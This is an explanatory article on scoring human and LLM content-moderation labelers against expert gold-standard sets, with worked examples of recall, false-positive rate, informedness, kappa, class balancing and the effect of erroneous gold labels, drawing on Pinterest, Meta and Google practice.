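# Measuring the quality of content-moderation decisions against a gold-standard dataset

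## Labelers, reference answers and the four possible outcomes

Content moderation means finding posts, images, comments and advertisements that break an online platform's rules, and acting on them. Platforms write these rules as policies, such as one for adult content and another for harassment. A person or a program compares an item with a policy and gives it a moderation label, which is a yes or no answer to whether the item breaks that policy. Whether to remove the item, issue a warning or do nothing is a separate decision, and platforms collect some labels only for counting, with no effect on the posts.

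To find out how often its labels are wrong, a platform needs better answers to compare them with. Usually, policy specialists label a fixed collection of items, called a gold-standard set or gold set, and the platform treats their labels as correct. It can then score any reviewer or AI system that labels the same items. *Decision Quality Evaluation Framework at Pinterest* (Tian, Paine and colleagues, 2026) describes how the image-sharing platform's gold set works.

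### Who produces the labels

Most human labels come from large teams of reviewers, many of whom work for outside vendors. They are trained on the policies but did not write them. Their accuracy varies, and *Supporting Human Raters with the Detection of Harmful Content* (Thomas, Kelley and colleagues, 2024), a Google study, lists some reasons: ambiguous cases, missing local context, policies that change quickly, and reviewers who know one policy better than another.

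Tian and colleagues arrange Pinterest's labelers in a pyramid. Policy experts are at the top; they write the policies and have the final say on what they mean. Subject-matter experts come next, and the labels from these highly trained specialists make up the gold set. Leads, who are experienced reviewers, rank third and oversee the rest. Ordinary reviewers and automated systems form the base; they are cheap and plentiful but less trustworthy. This ranking is partly an assumption of the method, because comparing labels against a standard set by the specialists cannot show that the specialists are wrong. A platform can also treat several people as one labeler, for instance by asking three reviewers and taking the answer that at least two give.

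A large language model (LLM), the kind of AI system behind chatbots, can act as a labeler when given a policy and a question. In the Google study, Thomas and colleagues used a simple prompt for election misinformation. It listed eight numbered rules, including one against misleading voters about the time or place of voting. They then cast the model as an expert content moderator and asked whether a comment broke the policy. They treated "Yes" as violating and "No" as not violating, and switched off the randomness in the model's output so that the same comment would get the same answer each time.

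*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes Pinterest's version, which also handles pictures and video. The model receives the images or key video frames, the title and other text, a policy description that specialists have reviewed, and a prompt. It returns a label with a short reason and a confidence level. The policy prompt is roughly 3,000 tokens long (a token is a word or a piece of one), so there is a lot of wording to get right or wrong. A score therefore applies to a model together with a particular prompt, not to a model such as GPT-5 on its own.

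### What depends on comparing them

The largest decision is whether to replace reviewers. Meta (2026), the owner of Facebook and Instagram, announced in March that it would deploy more advanced AI across its apps over the next few years and rely less on outside vendors, once the AI consistently did better than its current methods. It checks this by comparing the AI's decisions with those of its most experienced reviewers, according to Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026). LLMs have already taken over about half of Meta's human review requests, and the company plans to pass 90% for some types of content by the end of the year, according to a Financial Times investigation summarized in The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*. TikTok is making a similar move, which dismissed moderators are fighting, according to Elton's *TikTok is cutting human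 moderators in favour of AI* (2026).

Smaller choices come up far more often, such as which vendor should get the contract, which model is worth its price, and whether a recent edit to the prompt helped. Tian and colleagues point out that engineers can change an LLM's behavior in seconds by rewriting its prompt, whereas retraining a global workforce is slow and expensive. Engineers at Pinterest can edit a prompt, score it on the gold set and repeat until it reaches a target they chose beforehand.

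Platforms also publish their own estimates of prevalence, the fraction of content, or of views, on the live platform that is violating. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) put it at 0.07–0.08% for adult nudity and sexual activity on Facebook in the second quarter of 2026. Platforms estimate prevalence by labeling a sample, so the figure depends on the labelers as well as on the content. On Instagram, the figure for the same category rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11% in late 2025, and Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) attributed the apparent rise to better reviewer training and changed review workflows. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2024* (2024) gave a similar explanation for an apparent rise in violent content on Facebook. Pinterest uses an LLM for this kind of labeling, at less than a thirtieth of the cost of taking the majority of three reviewers.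 Dobi and colleagues require the model and its prompt to reach a minimum score on a gold set before a new prevalence figure goes live there.

### The four outcomes

All of this requires a reference answer for each item, and the choice of reference limits what a comparison can show. In the Google study, the reference was the verdict that Google's human raters had already given. The accuracy of about 90% that Thomas and colleagues report for their LLM is therefore its rate of agreement with those raters. A model cannot score higher than the raters on such a set, because when it is right and a rater is wrong, the disagreement counts as the model's error. A gold set labeled by experts, who settle doubtful items among themselves, can be used to score both reviewers and models.

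Take an invented reviewer who judges 1,000 gold items. According to the experts, 580 of them are violating and 420 are not. The reviewer flags 435 of the 580, and also flags 55 of the 420. Every item then falls into one of four boxes:

| | Violating (gold label) | Not violating (gold label) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Reviewer flags it** | 435 true positives (TP) | 55 false positives (FP) | 490 |
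| **Reviewer passes it** | 145 false negatives (FN) | 365 true negatives (TN) | 510 |
| **Total** | 580 | 420 | 1,000 |

"Positive", a term from medical testing, means that the labeler flagged the item, and "negative" means that the labeler did not. "True" and "false" indicate whether the experts agree with the labeler. A false negative is therefore a violation that the labeler let through, and a false positive is an acceptable item that the labeler flagged.

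The usual metrics are all calculated from these four numbers. In the formulas, N is the total number of items, here 1,000. A percentage point is the unit of a difference between two percentages, so going from 75% to 79% is a gain of 4 points.

| Metric | In words | Formula | The reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall (sensitivity, true-positive rate) | share of violating items flagged | TP / (TP + FN) | 435/580 = 75.0% |
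| Miss rate (false-negative rate, FNR) | share of violating items passed | FN / (TP + FN) | 145/580 = 25.0% |
| False-positive rate (FPR) | share of non-violating items flagged | FP / (FP + TN) | 55/420 = 13.1% |
| Specificity (negative recall) | share of non-violating items passed | TN / (FP + TN) | 365/420 = 86.9% |
| Precision | share of flagged items that are violating | TP / (TP + FP) | 435/490 = 88.8% |
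| Negative precision | share of passed items that are non-violating | TN / (TN + FN) | 365/510 = 71.6% |
| Accuracy | share of all items labeled correctly | (TP + TN) / N | 800/1,000 = 80.0% |
| F1 | harmonic mean of precision and recall | 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN) | 870/1,070 = 81.3% |
| Informedness (Youden's J) | recall minus false-positive rate | TP / (TP + FN) − FP / (FP + TN) | 61.9 points |
| Markedness | precision plus negative precision, minus one | TP / (TP + FP) + TN / (TN + FN) − 1 | 60.3 points |

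These metrics all come from the same four numbers, and some are redundant. Recall and the miss rate always add up to 100%, as do the false-positive rate and specificity. In Pinterest's published results, the negative recall column is the false-positive rate column with the signs reversed.

Recall divides by the total of the left-hand column of the two-by-two table (all violations), and the false-positive rate divides by the total of the right-hand column (all non-violations), so each describes how the labeler treats items of one known kind. Precision divides by the total of the top row (everything the labeler flagged) and gives the share of flagged items that are violations. A platform can estimate precision from its removals alone. Meta's *Precision* (2025) describes how the company does this by having people relabel a sample of the content it has acted on. Recall is harder to estimate because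 the gold set must also include violations that nobody flagged.

Figures about wrongful flags can also differ widely because they use different denominators. The reviewer's 55 wrongful flags are 13.1% of the innocent items, 11.2% of the flagged items and 5.5% of all items. Meta's precision on Facebook averaged around 91% in the first half of 2026, so about 9% of its enforcement actions there were mistaken. Meta has also reported that it wrongly removed less than 0.1% of all content produced in a quarter. Both figures can be true because most content is never removed. Meta's "false positive volume" is a count of wrongful removals, as Meta's *False Positive Volume* (2025) explains. This count will tend to grow with the platform even if the labelers get no worse.

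Cohen's kappa, often reported alongside these figures, measures how far two labelers agree beyond what chance would produce. It equals (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e), where p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected if both labelers kept their overall flagging rates but picked items at random. The invented reviewer agrees with the gold labels on 80% of items and would agree on about 50% by chance, so kappa is 0.60. Tian and colleagues use kappa mainly to test consistency between labelers. Reviewers who agree closely with one another but score badly on the gold set are probably all misreading the policy in the same way and need retraining on that point.

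### Why recall and the false-positive rate belong together

A labeler that flags all 1,000 items without looking at them has perfect recall, because it catches all 580 violations, but it also flags all 420 innocent items. A labeler that flags nothing has a false-positive rate of zero but catches no violations. A labeler that flags 49% of the items at random, the same share that the reviewer flags, will catch about 284 of the 580 violations and wrongly flag about 206 of the 420 innocent items, which is 49% of each group. Informedness is zero for all three labelers. Flagging 75% of the items at random would give a recall and a false-positive rate of about 75% each, so the reviewer's recall of 75% is evidence of skill only because the reviewer's false-positive rate is much lower, at 13%.

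In a pilot at Google, Thomas and colleagues used an LLM to clear harmless items from a live review queue before people saw them. The model cleared 41.5% of the queue and kept 95.1% of the violating content in it. Both figures are needed to judge the model, because one that cleared almost nothing could also keep 95.1% of the violations. Clearing 41.5% of the queue at random would have kept only about 58.5% of them.

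*"You" Is Not Toxic (2026)*, a study of LLMs that label online comments for toxicity, reports each labeler's false-positive rate and recall side by side. The labeler listed as Sonnet-100 had an excellent false-positive rate of 5.0% but a recall of only 38.2%.

Between the extremes, a labeler can usually gain recall by becoming stricter, but it also produces more false positives. Its recall and false-positive rate together are its operating point, and the same model can have several. On Pinterest's gold set for adult content, Tian and colleagues tested GPT-5 with one prompt meant to keep false positives low and another meant to balance the two kinds of error. The balanced prompt raised recall by 23.8 percentage points, but it also raised the false-positive rate by 17.0 points, an increase that recall alone would not show.

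Public claims about AI moderation often don't report both figures in the pair. In November 2026 Meta told the Guardian that its newer systems on average make 13% fewer mistakes than humans while finding 10% more actual violations (quoted in Dupré, 2026, *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*). The statement does not define a mistake. If an AI system improved on the invented reviewer by exactly these margins, it would catch about 478 violations instead of 435 and miss about 102. If "mistakes" means wrongful flags, these would fall from 55 to about 48. If it means all wrong labels, the total would fall from 200 to 174, but about 72 of those would be wrongful flags, up from the reviewer's 55. Meta employees told the Guardian that the AI often takes down posts it should leave up, and if "mistakes" means all wrong labels, both they and the company could be right.

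## Building a balanced gold-standard set and keeping it fixed

Recall and the false-positive rate both depend on which items are in the gold set. If most items are obvious cases, every labeler will score well. The gaming platform Roblox (2025) warns that a model can do well on an easy evaluation set and then fail on real traffic.

Harder and more varied sets are expensive, mainly because they take so much expert time. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) describes the process at Meta, where policy makers first label a few hundred examples to define the standard. Expert reviewers then train for a couple of months before producing a few hundred labels a week, and each round of correction adds several weeks. Going from a few hundred expert labels to a few thousand usually takes several months and raises the labeling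 cost at least tenfold.

A team therefore has to decide how to use its expert labels. Tian and colleagues list four competing qualities: trustworthy labels, broad coverage, large size and low cost. Pinterest chose the first two for its gold set and accepted a small, expensive set.

### How an item enters Pinterest's set

Pinterest adds items on a regular schedule, drawing candidates from sources that include user reports and prevalence samples, which are samples of content that people viewed. Reports alone would leave gaps because, as Dobi and colleagues point out, users under-report many harms and some don't report content they went looking for. Prevalence samples can catch this content. Pinterest also weights these samples toward items with high risk scores from its safety models, which in three policy areas raised the share of violating items to between 6 and 11 times what sampling by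 views alone would give.

Pinterest then chooses which candidates the specialists will see. It turns each image into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for similar images. An XGBoost model, which combines many small decision trees, uses the embedding to estimate the probability that the item is already in the gold set. A high probability score means the item resembles what the set already contains, so Pinterest favors candidates with low scores, a technique called inverse propensity sampling. If the chance of selection is proportional to one divided by the score, a candidate that scores 0.05 is 16 times as likely to reach the specialists as one that scores 0.8.

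This keeps the specialists from labeling the same kind of picture over and over. But the score reflects only the image, so a familiar stock photo with a new kind of coded caption would score high and probably be left out, even if the specialists ought to see the caption.

The subject-matter experts then label the chosen items and adjudicate the doubtful ones, and Pinterest ties each label to a particular version of the policy. Pinterest publishes the enlarged set as a new numbered version, which nobody can edit afterward. Publication triggers an automatic run that checks the set's coverage and scores the current labelers against it. The coverage result feeds into the next round of sampling.

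### How experts settle on a label

Tian and colleagues don't explain how Pinterest's specialists resolve their disagreements. Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026) give more detail in *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, for which they built a set of 4,000 posts from the social network Bluesky. Two of the researchers first labeled a pilot of 100 posts separately, using Bluesky's own definitions. They then went through every disagreement together and wrote a codebook with rules for edge cases such as artistic nudity and figurative violent language. After that, both labeled the whole set.

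The two researchers disagreed about 31 of 1,000 randomly chosen posts. They settled 21 through discussion, and a third researcher decided the other 10. Cohen's kappa for the project was 0.81, which is high. But the sample contained only about 27 violations, fewer than the number of disagreements, so deciding a few posts differently could have changed the measured recall considerably. The researchers were also outsiders who worked from public definitions, because Bluesky doesn't publish the rules its human moderators follow.

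Roblox has reviewers label a golden set that its policy experts picked by hand. It also tests its policy by sending the same examples to several people, and it revisits the policy or the training if they agree on less than 80% of them. This threshold is easier to meet when violations are rare. Two reviewers who each flagged 10% of the items at random would agree on 82% of them, since both would pass 81% and both would flag 1%. If they each flagged half of the items at random, they would agree on only 50%.

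Other teams use AI for part of the labeling. *CoPE* (Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues, 2025) describes binocular labeling, a method the team used to prepare data for a small moderation model. They write a policy and have an LLM reword it without changing its meaning. An AI tool then labels the same items under each wording. People review only the items whose two labels differ, correct the labels, and rewrite the parts of the policy that caused the confusion. The team repeats this until the two sets of labels match closely, with an F1 above 0.9. The method saves a great deal of labor, but nobody reviews an item if both wordings lead the tool to the same mistake.

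*Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (Berlin and Swanda, 2026) describes how the networking company Cisco uses an LLM to produce gold labels. The researchers write a long specification for each category (the one for harassment runs to more than 300 lines) and have the model apply it to each conversation. When models from different vendors disagree, the researchers treat this as a sign of a gap in the specification and add a ruling. They argue that people can't keep so many rules in mind, and some of their results support this. For nonviolent crime, three people using the full specification failed to agree unanimously on 301 of every 1,000 conversations, compared with 84 for three LLMs. For harassment the gap was small, with 43 for people and 38 for LLMs.

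Agreement among models doesn't make their labels correct, however. A gold set of this kind would also be a poor test of whether LLMs label better than people, because a model could score higher just by sharing the tendencies of the model that produced the reference labels. *RuleSafe-VL* (2026), a test of image-and-text moderation, used models more cautiously. Models drafted cases and gave provisional judgments, which helped decide what experts should review, but no model output counted as a final label.

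### Coverage and divergence

Pinterest runs two checks on each new version of its set. Both use the image embeddings, which another model sorts into 256 clusters of broadly similar content.

Coverage is the share of these clusters that have at least one item in the gold set. If the items fall into 192 of the 256 clusters, coverage is 75%, and labelers haven't been tested on the kinds of image in the other 64. A set of 1,000 items could reach 100% coverage with 745 items in one cluster and a single item in each of the other 255. High coverage therefore means that few kinds of image are missing entirely, but the set may still have too few items of some kinds to measure how well labelers handle them.

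The second check, Jensen-Shannon divergence, measures how far the mix of clusters in the set is from the mix in live traffic. Let d be a cluster's share of the gold set, p its share of live traffic and m the average of the two. The divergence is then

½ Σ d log₂(d/m) + ½ Σ p log₂(p/m),

where each sum runs over all the clusters. It is 0 if the two mixes are identical and 1 if they have no cluster in common. Here is an invented platform with only three clusters:

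| Cluster | Live traffic (p) | Gold set (d) | Average (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home decor | 90% | 20% | 55% |
| Swimwear | 9% | 40% | 24.5% |
| Nude art | 1% | 40% | 20.5% |

The first sum comes to 0.377 and the second to 0.466, so the divergence is half of their total, about 0.42.

A figure like that wouldn't be a reason to change the set. Tian and colleagues expect the gold set to differ from live traffic, because Pinterest oversamples rare content and edge cases, and they use the divergence to measure the difference. If the invented platform's gold set matched its live traffic, 900 of every 1,000 items would show home decor, and the specialists would spend most of their time confirming that pictures of furniture aren't pornographic. They would learn little about swimwear and nude art, where the labelers are more likely to make mistakes. Because of the oversampling, error rates on the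 gold set don't translate directly into error rates on the live platform.

Neither check uses the labels, so a set could do well on both and still contain hardly any violations. The team has to control the balance between violating and non-violating items separately.

### Why teams balance the classes

The case for balance comes from how chance affects informedness. Recall and the false-positive rate come from separate groups of items, so their chance errors are independent and their variances add up:

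variance of informedness = r(1 − r)/n₊ + f(1 − f)/n₋

Here r is recall, f is the false-positive rate, and n₊ and n₋ are the numbers of violating and non-violating items. The 95% margin of error is about 1.96 times the square root of this variance.

The invented reviewer from the previous section has a recall of 75% and a false-positive rate of 13.1%, so r(1 − r) is 0.1875 and f(1 − f) is 0.1138. Suppose the team tests this reviewer on 1,000 random items from a platform where 1% of content is violating. The sample would contain about 10 violating items and 990 others. The first term is then 0.1875/10, or about 0.019, and the second is about 0.0001, so nearly all the uncertainty comes from the 10 violating items. The margin is about ±27 points, so the reviewer's informedness, estimated at 62 points, could plausibly be anywhere from 35 to 89.

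With 500 items of each kind, the margin falls to about ±5 points for the same number of expert labels. The table gives the margin for other splits of 1,000 items:

| Violating share of the set | Margin on the reviewer's informedness |
|---|---|
| 1% | ±26.9 points |
| 5% | ±12.2 points |
| 10% | ±8.8 points |
| 30% | ±5.5 points |
| 50% | ±4.8 points |
| 56% | ±4.8 points |
| 70% | ±5.0 points |
| 90% | ±7.2 points |

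The team would need about 31,000 random items to match the margin of error of the even split. At 300 expert labels a week, that would take two years, whereas 1,000 labels would take less than a month.

The best split puts more items in the class where the labeler's results are less predictable. For a fixed total, the variance is smallest when n₊/n₋ equals the square root of r(1 − r) divided by the square root of f(1 − f). For this reviewer the two roots are 0.433 and 0.337, so the best violating share is 0.433/(0.433 + 0.337), or about 56%. For a labeler with a recall of 95% and a false-positive rate of 30%, the best share is about 32%. Since one gold set is used for many labelers, an even split is a sensible compromise, and the table suggests that a split somewhat off the best one loses very little precision.

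Recall estimates are imprecise when a set contains few violating posts. The random sample in the Bluesky set has about 27, so each one changes recall by almost 4 points. Majumdar and colleagues report a recall of 67% for Gemini 3.5 and 58% for GPT-5.6 on this sample, a difference of two or three posts, and the margin of error on the 67% alone is about ±18 points. In another part of their set, 346 of 1,000 posts are violating, and Gemini's recall of 87% has a margin of error of about ±4 points.

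Balance and size don't always matter this much. In *Balanced Accuracy*, Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025) studied a related problem at Meta, how to choose the AI or human judge that grades other models' answers. They also say that the ideal gold set is balanced, but in their simulations the choice of judge improved little beyond about 1,000 to 2,000 gold labels. Making violations rarer did only slight harm when they ranked the judges by a rescaled form of informedness. They drew each simulated judge's recall and false-positive rate at random from between 0 and 100%, so the best of the three candidates was often clearly better than the others. A platform comparing two versions of the same prompt, perhaps a point or two apart, would keep benefiting from a larger and better balanced set.

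Tian and colleagues describe Pinterest's adult-content set as well balanced but don't publish its size or exact split, so readers can't calculate the margins of error on Pinterest's results.

### Finding enough violations

Balancing the set in advance is hard because nobody knows an item's correct label until experts have assigned it. Collot and colleagues note that discarding surplus harmless items afterward would waste labels the team has already paid for. Teams therefore look for likely violations before labeling starts.

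Majumdar and colleagues took 1,000 posts that Bluesky had labeled as harmful and, for each one, searched 40 million other posts for the unlabeled post with the closest embedding. About 35% of these matches were violating, roughly 13 times the share among random posts. Berlin and Swanda combined 200 conversations that an existing system had flagged as suspicious with 1,000 that it had classified as safe, and later reweighted the results to match the real proportions. *AI vs. Human Moderators* (2025) balanced its dataset by subject instead, with 500 videos in each of three categories, one of which was drugs, alcohol and tobacco.

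A system can't be scored fairly on items it helped find. Bluesky's moderation system has a recall of 100% on the posts it had flagged and 0% on the lookalike posts, but both figures follow from how the researchers picked the posts. Only its recall on the random posts, about 12%, reflects how well the system performs.

The same problem can affect other labelers less visibly. If a platform fills its gold set with one classifier's alerts, the set will lack the violations that the classifier misses, and any labeler that misses the same ones will score too well. Pinterest's procedure reduces this risk by drawing on user reports, which don't depend on its classifiers, and on prevalence samples, which give even items with low risk scores some chance of selection.

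### What a fixed set makes possible

Because a published version never changes, Pinterest can compare labelers on the same items. If one vendor's reviewers were scored on this week's queue and another's on next week's, a difference in their scores might only mean that one queue was easier. The software company Stream sells a small-scale version of this called *Evaluations*, in which a customer saves up to 1,000 items, runs them through its moderation settings to get a baseline, and reruns them after each change.

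Scores from two versions of a gold set aren't comparable in this way, so labelers have to be retested after each release. Retesting an LLM is quick and cheap, but human reviewers have to spend hours on it and may remember some of the items.

A fixed set also helps Pinterest work out why an LLM's score has changed. In what Tian and colleagues call a system stability check, Pinterest periodically repeats the original baseline test with the same model, prompt and version of the gold set. The score should stay about the same. If it changes significantly, the cause is probably technical, such as a bug in the pipeline or a change in software the pipeline relies on. Dobi and colleagues add that the provider may have updated the model, so Pinterest locks in a model version where it can.

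Scores can vary between runs even when everything works. Lu, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *CaseLaw*, a study from the Chinese social platform Xiaohongshu, that an LLM can give different answers to the same content and prompt. A team needs to know how much its scores normally vary between reruns before it looks for a bug.

The other check is for content drift, meaning changes in what people post. Pinterest scores the LLM only on the items new in the latest release. If the model does much worse on them, the prompt may not cover some new kind of violation, so the team investigates and may rewrite the prompt.

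This second check is harder to interpret because Pinterest picks new items for being unlike the old ones, so they may be more difficult even if nothing on the platform has changed. It would be fairer to compare the model's score on a new batch with its scores on earlier batches when those were new. The batches may also be small. With 100 violating and 100 other items, the margin of error on the invented reviewer's informedness would be about ±11 points, so only a large decline would be detectable.

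Fixed sets become less useful over time because users invent new slang and new ways around the rules. Engineers who keep tuning a prompt on the same items may also end up fitting it to those items rather than to the policy. Pinterest addresses the first problem by continuing to publish new versions while preserving the old ones.

### Relabeling when the policy changes

A policy change can make a gold label wrong even though the item is the same. When Pinterest changes a policy, its specialists relabel the existing set under the new policy, and the team keeps both sets of labels. Comparing them shows what the change does in practice before any reviewer or model applies it.

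Suppose that Pinterest revises a policy and its specialists relabel the 1,000 items from the running example:

| | Violating under new policy | Not violating under new policy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violating under old policy | 540 | 40 | 580 |
| Not violating under old policy | 30 | 390 | 420 |
| Total | 570 | 430 | 1,000 |

The revision switches 70 items between violating and non-violating, even though the total number of violating items falls by only 10. Tian and colleagues show these changes in a Sankey diagram, where the width of each band represents the number of items that moved from one label to another.

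Based on the table's counts, a labeler that still applied the old policy perfectly would now have a recall of 540/570 (94.7%) and a false-positive rate of 40/430 (9.3%). Its informedness would drop from 100 points to about 85, even though its behavior hadn't changed.

Real revisions can be larger. Lu and colleagues built a test set of 50,000 Xiaohongshu posts about hostility between men and women, labeled on a four-level scale from safe to high-risk. When the policy changed, a fifth of them received a different label. The researchers used both sets of labels to test a system that judges a new post by a vote among similar past cases and adapts to a new policy when someone updates the stored cases.

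Chakrabarti and colleagues wrote stricter and looser versions of each policy and labeled the same texts under all of them, so that their model would have to read the policy instead of relying on a general sense of what is offensive. Some subjects had 15 to 25 versions, each with its own set of correct answers.

Once the new labels are ready, Pinterest scores every labeler against them alone. A labeler that has become worse at applying the unchanged rules can keep the same overall score if it improves on the changed items, although Tian and colleagues argue that its score would fall and reveal the problem. In the example, a rewritten prompt might get 30 more of the 70 changed items right and 30 more of the 930 unchanged items wrong, which would leave its accuracy the same. Pinterest has both the old and new labels, so it could detect this by scoring the changed and unchanged items separately.

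## When the gold labels are wrong or disputed

Policy specialists make mistakes even when a policy stays the same, and with some labels they settle questions that the policy leaves open. Both problems affect every labeler's scores, though not always equally.

### Reliability and correctness

Tian and colleagues assess labelers on correctness, which is how well their answers match the gold set, and reliability, which is how consistently different labelers answer. Pinterest measures reliability with Cohen's kappa, which adjusts agreement for chance. Kappa doesn't require gold labels, only items that two labelers have both judged.

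Suppose two reviewers label the 1,000 items from the running example. Both flag 420, both pass 530, and each flags 25 that the other passes. They agree on 950 items, so p_o is 0.95. Each flags 44.5% of the items, so by chance they would both flag 19.8% (0.445²) and both pass 30.8% (0.555²), which makes p_e about 0.506. Kappa is therefore (0.95 − 0.506)/(1 − 0.506), or about 0.90 out of a maximum of 1.

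Now suppose that the policy bans drawn nudity as well as photographs, but both reviewers learned in training that drawings are allowed. If 150 of the 580 violating items are drawings, both reviewers approve all 150. If each catches 415 of the 580 violations and wrongly flags 30 of the other 420 items, each has a recall of 71.6% and an accuracy of 80.5%. Each reviewer gets almost one item in five wrong, even though the two rarely disagree.

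Tian and colleagues attribute high reliability with low correctness to a shared misreading, in this case of the rule about drawings. A low kappa instead suggests that the policy is ambiguous or the training hasn't worked, and is a reason to review both.

The reviewers in the example would get the same scores if they were right about drawings and the specialists were wrong. Neither kappa nor the gold-set score shows which group is right, so somebody has to check the policy. At Pinterest, the policy experts would do this.

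### What wrong gold labels do to a score

Let P be the fraction of gold "violating" labels that are right, and N the fraction of gold "non-violating" labels that are right. Let r be a labeler's true recall and f its true false-positive rate. Assume for now that the labeler's errors are independent of the experts', meaning that the labeler's chance of flagging an item depends on whether the item really violates the policy, not on whether the experts labeled it correctly.

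Among the items with a gold label of "violating", a fraction P really are violating, and the labeler flags a share r of them. The remaining 1 − P are harmless, and the labeler flags a share f of those. Therefore

measured recall = P·r + (1 − P)·f

and, by the same reasoning for the other gold label,

measured false-positive rate = (1 − N)·r + N·f.

Subtracting the second from the first gives

measured informedness = (P + N − 1)(r − f).

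Suppose the invented reviewer's true recall is 75%, the true false-positive rate is 13.1%, P is 0.95 and N is 0.97. Measured recall falls to 71.9%, and the measured false-positive rate rises to 15.0%. The multiplier is 0.92, so a true informedness of 62 points is measured as 57. *Sparse Robust Classification via the Kernel Mean* (2015) gives an equivalent formula for balanced error, the average of the miss rate and the false-positive rate.

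A perfect labeler would score only 92 on this gold set. Every labeler's informedness is multiplied by the same 0.92, so their ranking by informedness doesn't change and the gaps between them shrink by 8%. Rankings by recall alone are less reliable. A labeler with a recall of 80% and a false-positive rate of 10% would have a measured recall of 76.5%, while one with a recall of 79.5% and a false-positive rate of 40% would have a measured recall of 77.5%. The second would score higher because it flags more of the harmless items that the experts mislabeled as violations.

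P and N also depend on the mix of items. If experts correctly label 99% of violating items and 99% of harmless ones, then on an evenly split set P and N are both 0.99 and the multiplier is 0.98. On 1,000 random items with 10 violations, the same experts would find about 10 real violations and wrongly label about 10 of the 990 harmless items as violating. P would be about 0.5, and the reviewer's 62 points would be measured as about 31. A balanced set therefore reduces the error from expert mistakes as well as from chance.

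However, experts are probably not equally accurate on both kinds of set, because the items added to balance a set tend to be harder to label. The two researchers who labeled Bluesky posts for Majumdar and colleagues disagreed on 31 of the random posts, 120 of the posts that resembled moderated ones, and 163 of the posts that Bluesky had labeled as harmful. They agreed on every post in the set's safe group. Most of the disagreements were over rude, intolerant or threatening content.

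### When a labeler shares the experts' mistakes

Errors in moderation decisions are often not independent of errors in the gold labels. An LLM may repeat the mistakes of the specialists who labeled the gold set if engineers tuned its prompt on that set, and human reviewers may do the same if those specialists trained them.

A second reviewer might do exactly as well as the first on the items the experts labeled correctly, but repeat every one of the experts' mistakes. With the same P and N, this reviewer's measured recall would be 76.3% and measured false-positive rate 12.7%, giving a measured informedness of 64. The second reviewer's true informedness is only about 54, so the first reviewer is better, by 62 to 54, even though the second scores higher against the gold set, by 64 to 57.

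Medical researchers have a similar problem when they evaluate new tests against an imperfect reference test. In simulations from *A general framework for comparative Bayesian meta-analysis of diagnostic studies*, the bias in the difference between two tests' sensitivity or specificity was fairly small under realistic conditions. It was large only when one test's errors closely followed the reference test's errors and the other test's did not. Odds ratios were more biased, even when the errors were unrelated, which is a reason to report differences in percentage points, as Pinterest does.

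Using an LLM as the reference creates this kind of bias when evaluating other LLMs. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) tested the most accurate model from each provider as a judge of other models' answers. Each judge overrated models less accurate than itself, because it accepted wrong answers that it would have given too, and it underrated models that were more accurate. Some judges also greatly overrated models from their own provider. The bias could be even larger with yes-or-no moderation labels, because two labelers that are both wrong always agree, while two models that both get a ten-option question wrong may pick different options.

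A team that knows P and N can correct for independent errors by dividing the measured informedness by P + N − 1. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) gives a similar correction for LLM judges, which also requires that the judge's errors be independent of the human annotators'. A team that doesn't know P and N exactly can try several values for each. *The Role of AI-Based Software BrainScan*, a study of software that checks head scans for strokes, recalculated the software's accuracy under nine combinations of assumed error rates in the radiologists' reference readings. If the measured informedness were 57, the true figure would be 58 with P and N both at 0.99, and 67 with P at 0.90 and N at 0.95.

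### A reference that includes the labeler's own answers

If a labeler's own answers helped produce the gold labels, its errors can't be independent of those labels. *OR-Bench* (Cui, Chiang and colleagues, 2025), which tests how often chatbots refuse harmless requests, is an example. It contains 80,000 prompts written by an LLM, and a panel of three other LLMs used majority votes to filter out prompts that really were toxic.

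To check the panel, the research team collected five labels for each of 100 prompts: one from each of three workers, one from the panel and one from a member of the team. They treated the majority label as correct. The researcher matched it on 94 prompts and the panel on 93, and the team concluded that the panel reached over 98% of expert performance. But the researcher and the panel were both scored against labels that their own votes had helped decide.

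If all five labelers had tossed coins, each would have matched the majority about 69% of the time instead of 50%, because a labeler is in the majority whenever at least two of the other four agree. If each had been right 80% of the time, independently of the others, each would have matched the majority about 81% of the time. The inflation is small for good labelers and large on items where they are close to guessing.

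Who voted probably mattered more in this case. The three workers could outvote the researcher and the panel together, so a researcher who was right lost a point whenever all three workers made the same mistake. Cui and colleagues suggest that the workers lacked the knowledge to judge some prompts.

The published percentages imply that 25 of the 100 prompts were toxic, and that the panel let four of them through and the researcher let two through. From the panel's four misses, Cui and colleagues estimate that about 1.8% of the prompts that get through the filter are toxic. Allowing only for sampling error, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from just under 1% to about 4%. The panel's three models are also among the 32 that the benchmark scores. Cui and colleagues acknowledge that this may favor those three models, but they expect the effect to be limited.

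*When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) describes a safer procedure, from a study comparing automatic methods of judging AI agents that deal with customers. Two people labeled 120 conversations without being shown any automatic verdicts or the existing gold answers. They disagreed on at least one point in 62 of the conversations. They then met to settle each disagreement, wrote down their reasons and kept the original labels, so others can see how much of the reference was in dispute.

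### Rechecking a gold set

Dobi and colleagues publish results for two policy areas at Pinterest and note that specialists had re-adjudicated the gold set for the first area once. They don't report how the specialists chose the items to recheck. They also don't report how many labels changed, which would have given readers a rough idea of P and N.

When widely viewed items keep turning up as violations in Pinterest's daily prevalence samples, specialists study each one to decide whether it reveals an ambiguity in the policy, a new kind of threat or a false detection by the LLM. Pinterest then uses the false detections to update the gold sets and the prompt.

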